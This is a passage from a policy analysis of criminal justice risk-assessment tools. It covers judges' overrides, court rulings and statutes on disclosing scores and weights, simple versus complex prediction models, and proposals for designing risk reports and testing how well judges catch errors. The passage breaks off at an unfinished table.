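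Both groups used facts that the tool had left out, but only the better judges chose facts that mattered. A list of the tool's factors would have shown every judge that the score didn't include the address, and might have encouraged the worse judges to add it. To avoid that mistake, they needed evidence of how weakly an address predicts trouble.

Current charges can also mislead judges. In Kleinberg and colleagues' study of pretrial release in New York City, summarised in *Man and machine*, judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a risk of 48%. They were most likely to release high-risk defendants when the charge was minor, and tended to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous when the charge was serious. These judges gave the charge too much weight overall, but the better judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did well by responding to particular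 details of an offence. A judge who overrides a score because of "the charge" could be giving it too much weight or responding to useful details.

### How well a simple rule predicts a judge

A judge whose decisions follow a simple formula will often agree with a points tool without consulting it, because both start from the same facts. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* used court data from 22,361 bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, to test whether small decision trees could predict the decisions of each of 21 magistrates. These trees are short chains of yes-or-no questions about matters such as the defendant's age, pending cases and previous warrants. The study did not examine how magistrates react to a risk score.

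Every good tree the researchers could find for a magistrate got some of the same cases wrong, and these made up between 2% and 33% of the magistrate's decisions. With those cases set aside, the trees correctly predicted between 75% and 100% of each magistrate's remaining decisions, and at least 85% for 17 of the 21 magistrates. These rates are high partly because the hardest cases were removed and partly because most decisions went the same way. Magistrates refused a personal bond (release without paying money first) in 82.5% of all cases, so always guessing "refused" would be right that often without any information about the defendant.

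The trees also differed considerably from one another. A magistrate's own decisions on similar cases matched about 76% of the time, but decisions by different magistrates matched only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. A young defendant's chance of release could therefore depend more on who heard the case than on anything in the record. A points tool would treat such defendants consistently, but it could give youth the wrong weight in every case.

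The unpredictable cases matter most for questioning a score. The researchers read the hearing records and police paperwork for a sample of them and found an explanation for each. Some contained data-entry mistakes or errors on a form. In others, the defendant had charges outside the county, or the magistrate mentioned a detail that the court database did not record. If a risk tool had used the same database, many of these decisions would have looked like unexplained overrides, even though the magistrate was responding to better information. A high override rate in court data may therefore partly reflect bad data.

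Judges' rules may be even shorter. Dhami and Ayton (2001), cited in *Man and machine*, found that a rule with only two factors gave the best fit for 75.5% of participants in a bail experiment. People who decide this way may not need a page of nine factors to reach their usual answer and, if given one, may look at only two of the factors.

### Did any court change the display?

None of these studies compared a bare label with the same score plus its factors.

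| Study | Stage | What judges were shown | What the study compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | Pretrial release | Risk level by phone, later with a recommendation | Before and after the recommendation, on both sides of a cutoff |
| Sloan and colleagues | Pretrial release | A risk score | Before and after the tool |
| Stevenson and Doleac | Sentencing | Worksheet with factors and recommendation | Sentences with and without the tool, and at different scores |
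| Tulane University | Sentencing | The same type of worksheet | Cases with and without a recommendation for an alternative |
| Bahl and colleagues | Sentencing | COMPAS scores | Before and after COMPAS |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | Pretrial release | The PSA's output, usually scores, factor values and recommendation | Full report or no report |
| Imai and colleagues | Pretrial release | Scores, factor values, criminal history events and recommendation | Full report or no report |
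| Angelova and colleagues | Pretrial release | An algorithm's recommendation | Overrides by different judges |
| *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* | Pretrial release | Case information and lawyers' arguments | Magistrates' decisions and simple rules |

Kentucky came closest, because judges there received the same risk level with and without advice. A similar comparison could test factor-level explanations. If a court that had shown only bands began to show points, researchers could measure the jump in judges' decisions at each cutoff before and after the change. Judges who read the points should treat scores on either side of a cutoff, such as 13 and 14, more alike, so the jump should shrink. It would also shrink if judges stopped paying attention to the scores, so researchers would need to check that decisions still varied with the score elsewhere on the scale.

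Even this test would not show whether judges catch mistakes. The most direct evidence on that comes from sentencing guidelines, which also turn facts about a case into a recommendation. Albright describes a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) of errors people made when calculating guideline recommendations. Errors that made the recommendation too high or too low affected the sentence, so judges did not catch and correct all of them.

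## What courts and statutes require to be disclosed

Judges do not catch every mistake in a guideline calculation, so it matters who else may see a risk score. The law can require disclosure of the score, the factor values that staff recorded for the defendant, and the weights. Each of these can be disclosed to the judge, the defence or the public, who can use it in different ways.

| | Judge | Defendant and lawyer | Public |
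|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Weigh it with other evidence | Argue that other evidence contradicts it | Compare results across groups, if names are removed |
| Answers | Compare them with the case file | Correct false ones | Usually nothing, because they are private |
| Weights | See what the score adds to facts already known | Calculate what a mistake changed, or argue that a factor counts too much | Test the tool and publish the results |

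Publishing defendants' answers to a risk assessment would expose their addictions and family troubles. In Indiana, pre-sentence reports are confidential by statute unless both the court and the convicted person authorise release, according to a note in the Indiana Supreme Court's *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010). The tool's weights contain no information about any defendant, so the main interest in hiding them is commercial.

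### What Eric Loomis could check

The best-known American ruling on risk scores with secret weights is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed that Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The sentencing judge cited the assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation and imposing two consecutive sentences, with six years of confinement in total.

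Loomis argued that he could not test a score whose weights the company kept secret. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court found a death sentence unconstitutional because it rested partly on information that the defence had no chance to deny or explain. The Wisconsin Supreme Court thought the comparison imperfect, because Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions with his answers, including 12 previous arrests and five or more returns to custody while on parole. He could check these answers against his own record and use other evidence to argue that the scores were wrong.

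On this reasoning, a defendant should see the score and the answers but has no right to the weights. Even the answers may have been incomplete, because the court described the 21 questions as covering static facts, mainly criminal history, but acknowledged that the scores also make limited use of facts that can change, such as criminal associates and substance abuse. Answers about facts that can change depend more on an interviewer's judgement than a count of arrests does, so a defendant has more reason to check them.

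### A true answer with a disputed weight

Checking the answers can reveal a false one, but it can't settle a dispute about how a true answer affects the score. Loomis, for example, argued that COMPAS counts being male as a factor that increases the risk of crime. The state replied that the tool is the same for men and women, and that the corrections department then compares each person with others of the same sex.

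Under the two accounts, Loomis's sex could move his score in opposite directions. If being male adds to the raw score, it raises his rank. Comparing him only with men would probably lower his rank, because men reoffend more often on average and so tend to have higher raw scores. Suppose his raw score is higher than 80% of all defendants' scores but only 70% of men's. He would get a 9 when compared with everyone and an 8 when compared only with men. The answers on the form are correct in both cases, so he could check them all and still not know whether his sex had counted against him.

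Northpointe's guide partly supports the state's account, because it divides the comparison groups by gender. But gender could also count in the raw score, and only someone with the formula could rule that out. The court accepted that using gender makes the scores more accurate. It also held that Loomis had not met his burden of proving, by clear and convincing evidence, that the judge relied on his gender. Both conclusions may be right, but Loomis had to argue about a calculation that only the company could see. Secret weights also hampered Glenn Rodríguez, the New York prisoner whose COMPAS form contained a wrong answer.

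### Warnings in place of weights

The court did not order the company to disclose the weights. Instead, it required every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS assessment to carry written warnings:

- The company has kept the weights secret.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
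- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population.
- Its developers built it for the corrections department's decisions, not for sentencing.

These warnings are the same for every defendant, so they give a judge a reason to be cautious but no way to tell which scores to be cautious about. A judge who reads that the weights are secret does not learn whether that matters in the case at hand. In the parole experiment described earlier, showing people a chart of a tool's bias did not help them reject wrong recommendations.

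The court also barred judges from using a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may consider it when deciding whether the person can be supervised safely in the community, but it may not be the deciding factor, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

These limits are hard to apply, because a judge who decides that someone cannot be supervised safely in the community has usually decided to imprison him. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a separate opinion, writing that judges may "consider" a score but may not "rely" on it. An appeal court can seldom tell which the judge did. In this case the sentencing judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted that.

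The judge also said that the score had reinforced what he already thought about Loomis's record. The Supreme Court noted, however, that COMPAS scores are based largely on criminal history. If most of Loomis's score came from the record the judge had just read, the score mostly repeated that record and added little independent support for his view.

Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but wanted judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, so that appeals courts would have something to review. She wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides at oral argument how COMPAS works, and that "[f]ew answers were available". She also called it a mistake for the court to have refused the company's offer of a brief on the tool's history and accuracy.

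### Indiana and the use of a known score

Indiana's courts instead considered whether a score may influence a sentence at all. Their cases involved the LSI-R, whose 54 items all count equally, so the weights were known. In *Rhodes v. State* (2008), decided by the Indiana Court of Appeals, a man appealed his thirty-year sentence for dealing in cocaine. The trial judge had treated his LSI-R score as an aggravating factor, meaning a reason for a longer sentence.

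The appeal judges held in *Rhodes* that this was improper as a matter of law, but they upheld the thirty-year sentence. The score appeared to repeat facts that the trial judge had already weighed, such as criminal history, education and employment, which risked counting them twice. It also covered leisure and recreation, which the appeal judges thought was of questionable value. They identified both problems from the names of the topics alone.

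Two years later the Indiana Supreme Court was more favourable to risk scores in *Malenchik*. A 20-year-old had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property, admitted being a habitual offender, and received six years, two of them suspended. His pre-sentence report gave an LSI-R score of 41, labelled high risk, and a more detailed breakdown. The trial judge mentioned the score alongside the defendant's record and dishonesty. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the other evidence independently supported it. It ruled that scores may inform a judge's decision but not replace it.

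The two courts disagreed less than it first appears. Under *Malenchik*, a judge still cannot treat a score as an aggravating or mitigating circumstance or use it to determine the length of a sentence, but may use it to decide how the sentence is served, for example under what supervision. The Court of Appeals saw the score's overlap with other evidence as a reason to exclude it, while the Supreme Court considered the assessment a useful way to organise information about risk and treatment and let the trial judge decide how much weight to give it.

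Trial judges may also give a score no weight. In the companion case, *J.S. v. State* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court found no error in a trial judge's decision to disregard an LSI-R score, according to *Case Clips*, a digest from Indiana's Office of Court Services.

The ban on using scores as aggravating factors has had little force on appeal. The Indiana Lawyer's *COA affirms sex offender's sentence* reports that Ronald Kayser's trial judge improperly counted his risk scores as an aggravating factor. In August 2019, the Indiana Court of Appeals (2019) nonetheless upheld his consecutive sentences of two and five years. The original sentences also stood in Rhodes, Malenchik and Loomis. Judges nearly always have other reasons for a sentence, so an appeal over the use of a score is hard to win even when the judge misused it.

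### A defendant who got the questions and the points

Defendants can win appeals over access to a risk assessment even when challenges to its use fail, as the Kansas Court of Appeals' decision in *State v Walls* (2017) shows. John Keith Walls pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, and the guidelines called for probation. The LSI-R rated him high risk, which allowed the judge to place him under community corrections instead of ordinary court supervision. Walls objected that he had no alcohol or drug problem and that his record contained only non-violent misdemeanours.

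His lawyer asked for the assessment and received only the cover page, which gave numbers for general areas. She couldn't tell from it which answers had made her client high risk. The prosecution opposed releasing more, and the trial judge agreed. State law entitled the defence to "diagnostic reports", but the judge reasoned that only a medical professional could produce one.

The Kansas Court of Appeals cancelled the sentence and ordered a new hearing, with the defence given access to the questions, the answers and the number assigned to each. The court held that state law required the judge to show the defence the pre-sentence investigation, which included the LSI-R. It also held that withholding the LSI-R violated due process, because the judge had to rely on the score and Walls had no opportunity to show that it was wrong. The judge had to rely on it because the law allowed community corrections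 only for people who scored at moderate risk or above on the LSI-R.

The judge in Loomis was not supposed to treat the COMPAS score as decisive, but the judge in Walls could not have imposed that form of supervision without the LSI-R. The more legal effect a score has, the stronger the case for letting the defendant examine it. Although the results differed, both rulings treat the answers as something the defendant should be able to check, and neither gives access to trade secrets. The Kansas judges excluded proprietary material from their order, noting that Walls had not asked for any. He could still reconstruct his total because every LSI-R item counts equally, but a defendant with the same rights could not reconstruct a COMPAS score from the report.

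The Kansas ruling is also unpublished, which limits its value as precedent. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017, so there is no national rule on whether a defendant may see the weights.

### Trade secrets in criminal cases

Companies have sometimes had to give an expert access to their tools. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that COMPAS's owners imposed strict confidentiality terms on the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin when she was an expert witness in *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), a federal case in New York. An expert with that access can test whether a tool works as claimed. But access requires a judge's order and has to fit a lawsuit's timetable, so it is little help to a defendant who will be sentenced next month.

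Nguyen and colleagues also describe Rebecca Wexler's argument that trade-secret protections developed for civil disputes are harmful and unnecessary in criminal cases. She proposes narrow disclosure to the defence instead, under a protective order that forbids the lawyer to pass the information on. This would answer most of the commercial objection by keeping the information from competitors, but the weights would not be public, so researchers could not use them to test the tool independently.

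The law can at least fix the secrecy. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) contrasts COMPAS, which anyone with statistical training could assess if the company had to disclose it, with advanced AI systems that remain hard to evaluate even with full access. The paper's ratings of how well institutions govern such tools are one author's judgements, but this contrast doesn't depend on them.

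*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* presents government disclosure requirements as less likely, and proposes relying on companies' own codes of conduct, impact statements and whistleblower protections. These might expose bad design over time, but they would not give a defence lawyer the tool's weights before a hearing.

### Statutes that open the tool

Idaho has gone furthest in requiring disclosure of pretrial risk tools. Its 2019 law, Idaho Code section 19-1910, gives the public access to the records used to build and validate a tool. Either side in a criminal case may also review all the calculations and data behind the defendant's own score, and nobody may use a trade-secret claim to block that review.

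The law covers only pretrial tools, although Idaho courts have also considered LSI-R scores at sentencing. A separate provision, cited by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, requires some Idaho pre-sentence reports to include current reoffending rates for people at low, moderate and high risk. A judge needs those rates to interpret a risk label, but they don't show how the defendant received that label.

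Virginia's 2025 law on AI tools in criminal justice, section 19.2-11.14 of its code, regulates how decisions are made more than what must be disclosed. A human must make any decision about release, sentencing or parole, and a tool's recommendation may not be its only basis. A lawyer can still object to a tool's use on any ground that existing law allows, but the statute creates no new right to the answers or weights that might support the objection.

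Some statutes focus on testing. Nguyen and colleagues found detailed rules in states such as California for checking how tools perform across groups, but little that protects the consistent treatment of similar individuals. Group-level checks do not help a defendant whose own score is wrong.

### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on "high-risk" systems. The list includes systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending and systems that help judicial authorities apply the law to facts. Three articles bear on what a person may see or question:

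| Article | Who benefits | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The organisation using the system | Enough transparency to interpret the output and use it appropriately, with instructions covering accuracy and limitations |
| 14 | The people overseeing the system | The ability to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too readily, and disregard or reverse its output |
| 86 | The person affected | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision |

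EU lawmakers have postponed the duties in Articles 13 and 14 for these uses until December 2027. Neither article specifically requires disclosure of the points for each factor. A developer might satisfy Article 13 with a good manual and a readable summary, and a court could know the system's error rate without knowing why one defendant scored 11. Article 86 comes closer to requiring a factor-level explanation, but the "main elements of the decision" may not be the elements of the score, and other laws can restrict the right to an explanation.

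It is also unclear whether the Act covers simple points tools. The Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. The fact that a clerk could add up the points by hand suggests that these tools are exempt, but they may still be covered because their developers usually derive the weights from data.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice described what a useful explanation might contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to understand the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, but giving her only a complex formula would not. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to give the information to a court or regulator, which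 would balance the two sides' interests.

The ruling interprets the EU's general data protection law, which does not cover criminal justice authorities when they prosecute crimes or carry out sentences. Its reasoning is still useful for risk scores because it leaves a judge to weigh secrecy claims, whereas the court in Loomis's case let the company's claim stand. But the explanation the ruling suggests is close to a counterfactual, the format that pretrial judges mistook for facts about the defendant. A defence lawyer with time to study the format might find it more useful.

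### The defence lawyer as questioner

When a defendant's lawyer can see the answers behind a risk score, the judge no longer has to find every mistake alone. A judge may have five minutes and no reason to suspect an entry, but the lawyer can go through the answers with the defendant, who knows whether he missed a hearing. If the lawyer disputes an entry, the judge can decide that specific dispute, which is easier than searching the page for errors. The Wisconsin Court of Appeals applied this reasoning to pre-sentence reports in *State v. Skaff* (1989), saying that nobody is better placed than the defendant to refute, explain or supplement one.

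If the lawyer also has the points, they can show by subtraction how much a mistake changed the score.

Defence lawyers have no reason to mention a mistake that lowers the score, but prosecutors do, so both sides need the same report to bring out errors in either direction. Prosecutors may also use a score for purposes it was not meant to serve. Loomis's pre-sentence report cautioned that risk scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence, yet the prosecutor told the judge that Loomis's high scores were factors in deciding the appropriate sentence. A defence lawyer who knows the tool's limits can object to such an argument at once.

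However well lawyers argue, the judge must still decide some questions, such as whether youth should count for or against an 18-year-old. Lawyers also can't help where they have no chance to speak, as in the Utah counties where judges made the first release decision without a hearing.

When a tool's weights are secret, the lawyers know as little about them as the judge does. Loomis's expert, David Thompson, testified that the sentencing court did not know how COMPAS compared a person with others, or even which state's population it used. He could point out what information was missing but could not supply it, and the lawyers before the Supreme Court could explain little more.

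Access also has to come early enough to be useful. Kansas law gives both sides a reasonable time to read the report before sentencing. Walls won his right to the full assessment only on appeal, after the judge had used the score to choose his supervision.

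## Designing reports and hearings so that judges can check a score

John Keith Walls had to appeal to see the answers behind his score. A court can avoid such disputes by deciding in advance what a risk report contains, when the judge sees it and what the judge must write afterwards. None of the studies of real courts compared these options, so the case for most of them depends on interviews, experiments with members of the public and how the scores are calculated.

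### Entries, records and points

The report should show each factor value with the record behind it, including the court, the date, the case number and how staff matched the record to the defendant. A lawyer who sees only "prior convictions: 3" may have no reason to suspect an error, but may notice an unfamiliar case number. These details make the report longer. Because some are private, they should go to the judge and both lawyers but not into a public file.

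The report should also name the databases that staff searched. Imai and colleagues explain that the trial excluded people whose out-of-state records Utah's software could not read, because it could not produce a PSA for them. Software that scored them anyway would treat an unread record as a clean one, and the judge would have no reason to doubt the low score.

Listing the points for each factor lets the judge work out how much a doubtful entry affects the score. It also shows the officer filling in the form how many points each answer carries, which makes the score easier to manipulate. Keeping the points secret would do little to prevent this. Glenn Rodríguez worked out the effect of one secret COMPAS item from a few other prisoners' reports, and an officer who scores hundreds of people could learn much more.

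### Facts counted twice and facts left out

The report could mark each factor that also helped set the guideline range, with a note such as "also raised the guideline range from 12–18 to 18–24 months." Calling the factor "double counted" would suggest a mistake, when the legislature may have intended both effects. Some judges may still subtract the marked points and treat the remainder as a corrected estimate, so the note should include a warning against this.

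A list of relevant facts that the tool ignores would address a common complaint from judges, but it could also lead them to give those facts too much weight. In Angelova and colleagues' study, the less successful judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, a weak sign of risk. Each fact should therefore come with a short note on whether it predicts anything. For example, "Employment: adds little once age is known" is more useful than "Employment: not counted". If nobody has tested a fact, the report should include that.

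The list of factors the tool does use must also be complete. *Cuando un algoritmo opaco decide si un preso está listo para reinsertarse*, an article from infoLibre, reports that outsiders have obtained the list of 43 variables in RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, but not their weights. According to the tool's manual, sex, age, nationality and legal status also affect the result. Someone who had only the list of 43 could easily conclude that nationality had no effect.

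### The observed rate and its uncertainty

A report should show the reoffending rate beside a risk band, particularly when the outcome is rare. A 2024 audit published by the Catalan Department of Justice found that RisCanvi missed between 40% and 100% of the people who later did what it was meant to predict. Only about 5% reoffended, and the auditors concluded that no set of cutoffs could do well on every measure.

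Suppose that 50 of 1,000 prisoners will reoffend, and a tool flags as high risk 60% of those 50 and 24% of the other 950. Of the 258 people flagged, only 30, or about 12%, will reoffend. A judge who reads "high risk" is unlikely to guess a figure that low.

The rate also needs a margin of error, because it comes from a limited number of earlier defendants. If a share *p* of *n* people reoffended, the usual 95% margin is approximately

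*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If 180 of 400 people reoffended, the rate is 45% and the margin runs from 40% to 50%. If 18 of 40 did, the rate is the same but the margin runs from 30% to 60%. The margin accounts only for chance variation in the sample, not for crimes the police never detected or changes since the data were collected, so a narrow margin can make a judge too confident.

Researchers can also estimate how uncertain a model's prediction is for each defendant. Del Prete, Mashaallah and Amato, in *Uncertainty and Explainability for Equitable Recidivism Prediction*, ran a complex model 200 times on each defendant in the COMPAS data, randomly switching off parts of it each time. The predictions varied more for younger defendants. About 29% of Black defendants had highly variable predictions, compared with 20% of white defendants.

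A report could flag such cases, but the typical variation was under 5 percentage points for both groups. That is small compared with the uncertainty about whether any particular person will reoffend, and a judge might take the absence of a flag to mean that the score is nearly certain.

### When the judge sees the score

A court could withhold the score until the judge has formed a first view of the case. In Green and Chen's experiment, members of the public predicted more accurately when they formed their own view before seeing the score. DeMichele and colleagues cite experiments in which arbitrary reference numbers influenced trial judges, and they suggest using a risk tool as a check on intuition. A judge who reads the score first may never form a separate view, but one who has already noted a view can see that the score differs from it and look for the reason.

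At sentencing, the judge could read the pre-sentence report without its risk page and write a provisional decision before seeing that page. This takes extra time, and people tend to defend what they have already decided. The pretrial judges in Yacoby and colleagues' study kept their decisions after seeing counterfactuals. A provisional decision written privately would be easier to abandon than one announced in court. Courts with no time for this step could at least print the factors above the score, though this layout is untested.

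Withholding the score altogether, as Pennsylvania does, prevents it from prejudicing the judge but also hides its errors. A court could instead withhold the score only from the judge and give the full report to both lawyers, who could correct the entries before the tool makes its recommendation.

### Written reasons and training

When a judge gives a written reason for an override, an appeal court can review it and researchers can see which facts judges think the tool missed. The main objection is the extra work. *Judging Risk* describes a federal lawsuit over bail in Harris County, Texas, where judges had departed from pretrial staff's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. The appeal court refused to require written explanations for denying release, because the county would have had to produce "50,000 written opinions per year".

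Requiring judges to give reasons only when they override a score makes following it the quickest way to finish a case, which slightly discourages busy judges from questioning it. A better rule would require the judge to write one line whenever a lawyer disputes an entry, whichever way the judge decides. In that line, the judge could name the entry and state whether they accepted it.

Training would help judges use the report's contents. *Judging Risk* reports that Virginia's judges had received almost no training on risk assessment. In 2016 they gave alternative sentences to 42% of the people their tool rated low risk, and the rate varied greatly between judges and between circuits. Better training might reduce that variation, but it would not provide the treatment places that many judges lacked.

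DeMichele and colleagues recommend regular feedback between researchers and judges. This feedback should report outcomes for groups, because feedback on single outcomes made participants in Green and Chen's experiment less accurate. For example, researchers could tell a judge, "Of the 60 people with this score whom you released, 15 missed court."

### A simple model or a complex one explained afterwards

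The usual argument for using a complex model and explaining its results afterwards, instead of printing a simple model's points, is that the complex model predicts better. Courts therefore need to know how much accuracy they would lose by using a simple model.

In 2016, Ustun and Rudin published a method in *Machine Learning* for building accurate points tools. A computer searches directly for the whole-number weights that produce the fewest mistakes. Liu and colleagues presented a faster search in 2022, and in 2025 Langlade and colleagues searched among models that performed almost equally well for ones with smaller gaps between groups. The models that Singh and Castillo built for Catalan prisons are among the latest successors to this work.

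Singh and Castillo compared their simple models with CatBoost, which combines many decision trees. An outside audit had recommended replacing RisCanvi with CatBoost. Del Prete and colleagues compared a transformer, a kind of neural network, with a logistic regression.

| Data and measure | Simple model | Complex model |
|---|---|---|
| Catalan prisons: balanced accuracy | 70.0% | 70.7% |
| Catalan prisons: people wrongly flagged, of those who did not return | 43.0% | 46.6% |
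| Catalan prisons: people missed, of those who did return | 17.0% | 12.1% |
| COMPAS data: accuracy | 67.2% | 65.6% |
| COMPAS data: AUC | 0.713 | 0.719 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of people who returned to prison who had been flagged, and the share of people who did not return who had not been flagged. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. On both datasets, the complex model's advantage is less than one percentage point or absent, which is a small gain for a model whose scores a judge can't check by addition.

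The simple models were not reliably fairer than CatBoost. Among people released in 2019, the largest gap between groups in wrongful flags was 2.5 percentage points for the simple models and 11.4 for CatBoost, but in the data used to build the models, it was 30.1 points for the simple models and 17.8 for CatBoost. Singh and Castillo had to search specifically for fairer models to reduce the gap in both sets of data.

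The RisCanvi model in use had a balanced accuracy of 55.3% and missed 84.3% of the people who returned to prison. It is a logistic regression, so complexity does not explain its poor results. Singh and Castillo had about 17 times as much data to build their models and selected ones that weighted both kinds of mistake equally.

Del Prete and colleagues defend the complex model by arguing that it captures patterns a simple one misses. In one such pattern, three to five prior offences raised the prediction more for Black defendants than for white ones. In an additive points table, three prior convictions add the same number of points for everyone.

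They also calculated counterfactuals for 52 Black defendants whom the model had wrongly rated high risk. On average, a lower rating would have required the person to be older and have fewer prior offences, which a judge could learn from a points table in a few seconds.

A simple tool can still be a bad one. Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025) describes a table of ten factors that the Ministry of Justice commissioned from a psychologist in 1993. The table rates foreign prisoners without ties as high risk even if they have no other risk factors, and more than 200 court rulings cited it in 2024. RisCanvi is also a simple tool, but its weights are unpublished. Simplicity helps judges and lawyers only when somebody publishes the weights, tests them regularly and can change them.

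### A model report for the burglar

Suppose the court sentencing the 20-year-old burglar in the earlier invented case adopts these choices. His report might contain this table.

| Factor | Entry and record | Points (maximum) | At a nearby value | Guideline range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 20, from state identity card | 5 (5) | 4 points at 21 | No effect |
| Prior convictions | 3: theft, 2024, fingerprints match; burglary, 2025, fingerprints match; drug possession, 2025, name matches only | 3 (4) | 2 points for two convictions | Third conviction raises it from 12–18 to 18–24 months |
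| Current offence | Burglary, from guilty plea | 2 (3) | Up to 3 points for other offences | Sets the starting range |
| Juvenile record | One finding, 2022, from juvenile court file | 1 (1) | 0 points without a record | No effect |
| Total | | 11 (13) | High risk starts at 11 | |

Below the table, the report would add:

- **Reoffending:** Of 400 earlier defendants with 11 points, 180 (45%, margin 40–50%) had a new conviction within three years. Of 500 with 10 points, 215 (43%, margin 39–47%) did.
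- **Not counted:** Employment, which adds little once age is known. Housing, drug treatment and the defendant's role in the burglary, which nobody has tested.
- **Records searched:** Adult and juvenile courts in this state only.
- **Changes:** On 4 May an officer changed the number of prior convictions from 2 to 3 after a search by name.
- **Limits:** These rates do not show whether prison or supervision would make a new offence less likely.

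The drug conviction is the entry to check, because only the name matches. If it belongs to someone else, the score falls to 10 and the rating to moderate. But the reoffending rate falls by only 2 percentage points, and the two margins overlap. The error matters much more for the guideline range, which drops by six months.

The judge can also see how much of the score comes from youth, though the report cannot settle whether youth should shorten or lengthen the sentence. If the lawyer reports that the defendant has just completed drug treatment, the judge knows that the score doesn't include the treatment and that no local evidence shows how much it should matter.

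The report also does not show whether a points table with different weights would predict equally well, although the commission could publish that comparison once for the whole tool. The last note follows Imai and colleagues' warning that a harsher decision may not make someone with a high score any safer.

### When prosecutors quote a score that staff have lowered

Prosecutors can still cite a risk score after evaluators have corrected it. Singh and Castillo cite a 2026 report by Jiménez Arandia in the Spanish newspaper *Público* about prisoners who had received high RisCanvi scores. Evaluation teams lowered the scores and gave their reasons, but prosecutors then cited the tool's original scores in parole proceedings to oppose release. Singh and Castillo do not give the number of cases, and they describe the prosecutors' use of the scores as outside the tool's intended scope.

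A larger study suggests why an old score can remain influential. El Món's *Estos son los motivos del bloqueo sistemático de la fiscalía* describes Albert González-Jiménez's research on 2,764 Catalan court rulings from 2019 to 2024. The rulings concerned prosecutors' appeals against moving prisoners to open conditions, which let them spend part of their time outside prison. He concludes that risk tools give prosecutors more room to appeal when a prisoner's risk is medium or high. In serious cases the appeal suspends the move, so a non-binding score can still help keep a prisoner in closed conditions while the court decides.

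Reports should print the original score, the revised score and the reason for the change on the same line, and anyone who cites the original score should have to give the court the other two items. A prosecutor could still argue that staff were wrong to lower the score, but would have to address their reason. This is better than removing the original score from the file, which would stop prosecutors from quoting it but would also hide the change from anyone with good reason to question it.

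### Officers who adjust the answers

If prosecutors and judges ignore open corrections, staff have a motive to change the answers instead. An officer who thinks a defendant with 10 points needs closer supervision could count a doubtful conviction and raise the score to 11. Another officer could leave out a real conviction to help someone avoid prison. In both cases the points would add up correctly, and the judge would see nothing unusual.

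DeMichele and colleagues note that many tools let professionals adjust the result by their own judgement. A form should keep these adjustments separate from the factual answers and log every change to either. Answers may also be careless. DeMichele and colleagues cite research in which probation officers completed the required assessments but rarely used the scores, so they had little reason to check their entries.

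Courts can check the pattern of scores for signs of steering. Suppose about 300 people a year usually get each score from 9 to 12. If 220 people now get 10 and 380 get 11, staff may be pushing cases over a cutoff between those two scores. A second officer could also score a random sample of files without seeing the first officer's answers. *Judging Risk* reports that the First Step Act, a 2018 federal law, requires regular audits of how consistently prison staff carry out their assessments. Consistency alone is not enough, because two officers who both tend to round doubtful answers up will agree with each other.

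### Short hearings, long reports and unequal overrides

A judge with five minutes for a release hearing will not read every record in a defendant's report. The court can send the report to both lawyers beforehand and list unconfirmed entries at the top, for example "one conviction matched by name only". The judge can then decide those entries and turn to the rest only if someone disputes it. A report with no warning at the top will look as if somebody has verified it, so the heading should state what staff checked.

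The burglar's four factors fit in a small table, but RisCanvi's 43 would fill several pages. Moving factors with no points to a second page would shorten the first, but it would also move some errors there, such as a missing conviction that appears as a zero.

Reports that make mistakes easier to find could also help some defendants more than others. Virginia's judges could see the factors on the worksheet, yet their departures from the tool's advice disadvantaged Black offenders. If judges look harder for mistakes when they sympathise with a defendant, such reports could widen that gap. *Judging Risk* calls for continuing review and data that independent researchers can use. Courts should publish the reasons for overrides and the results by race, and combine several years of figures for judges who hear few cases.

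### Testing judges with planted errors

The most direct way to test a report is to put known mistakes into practice files and see who finds them. Singh and Castillo call for a related test of their own models, to establish whether the people who use risk scores understand them and make more accurate decisions. A test for sentencing judges could run as follows:

1. Prepare 24 realistic files, each with a pre-sentence report, court records and a risk score.
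2. Plant one error in some of the files, such as another person's conviction or a wrong date of birth. Make sure the correct fact appears elsewhere in the file, and include errors that lower the score as well as errors that raise it.
3. Randomly assign each judge to one display, such as the risk band alone, the band with a general warning, or the full report.
4. Ask for a sentence, the weight given to the score and a reason.
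5. Count an error as caught only if the judge identifies the false entry and stops relying on the points it added.
6. Count how often judges reject scores in the files without errors.

Each judge should see only one display. A judge who has just used the full report may start looking for mistakes in every later file, which would make the bare label seem better than it is.

Both counts are necessary, as these invented results show.

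| Display | Planted errors caught | Sound scores rejected | Difference |
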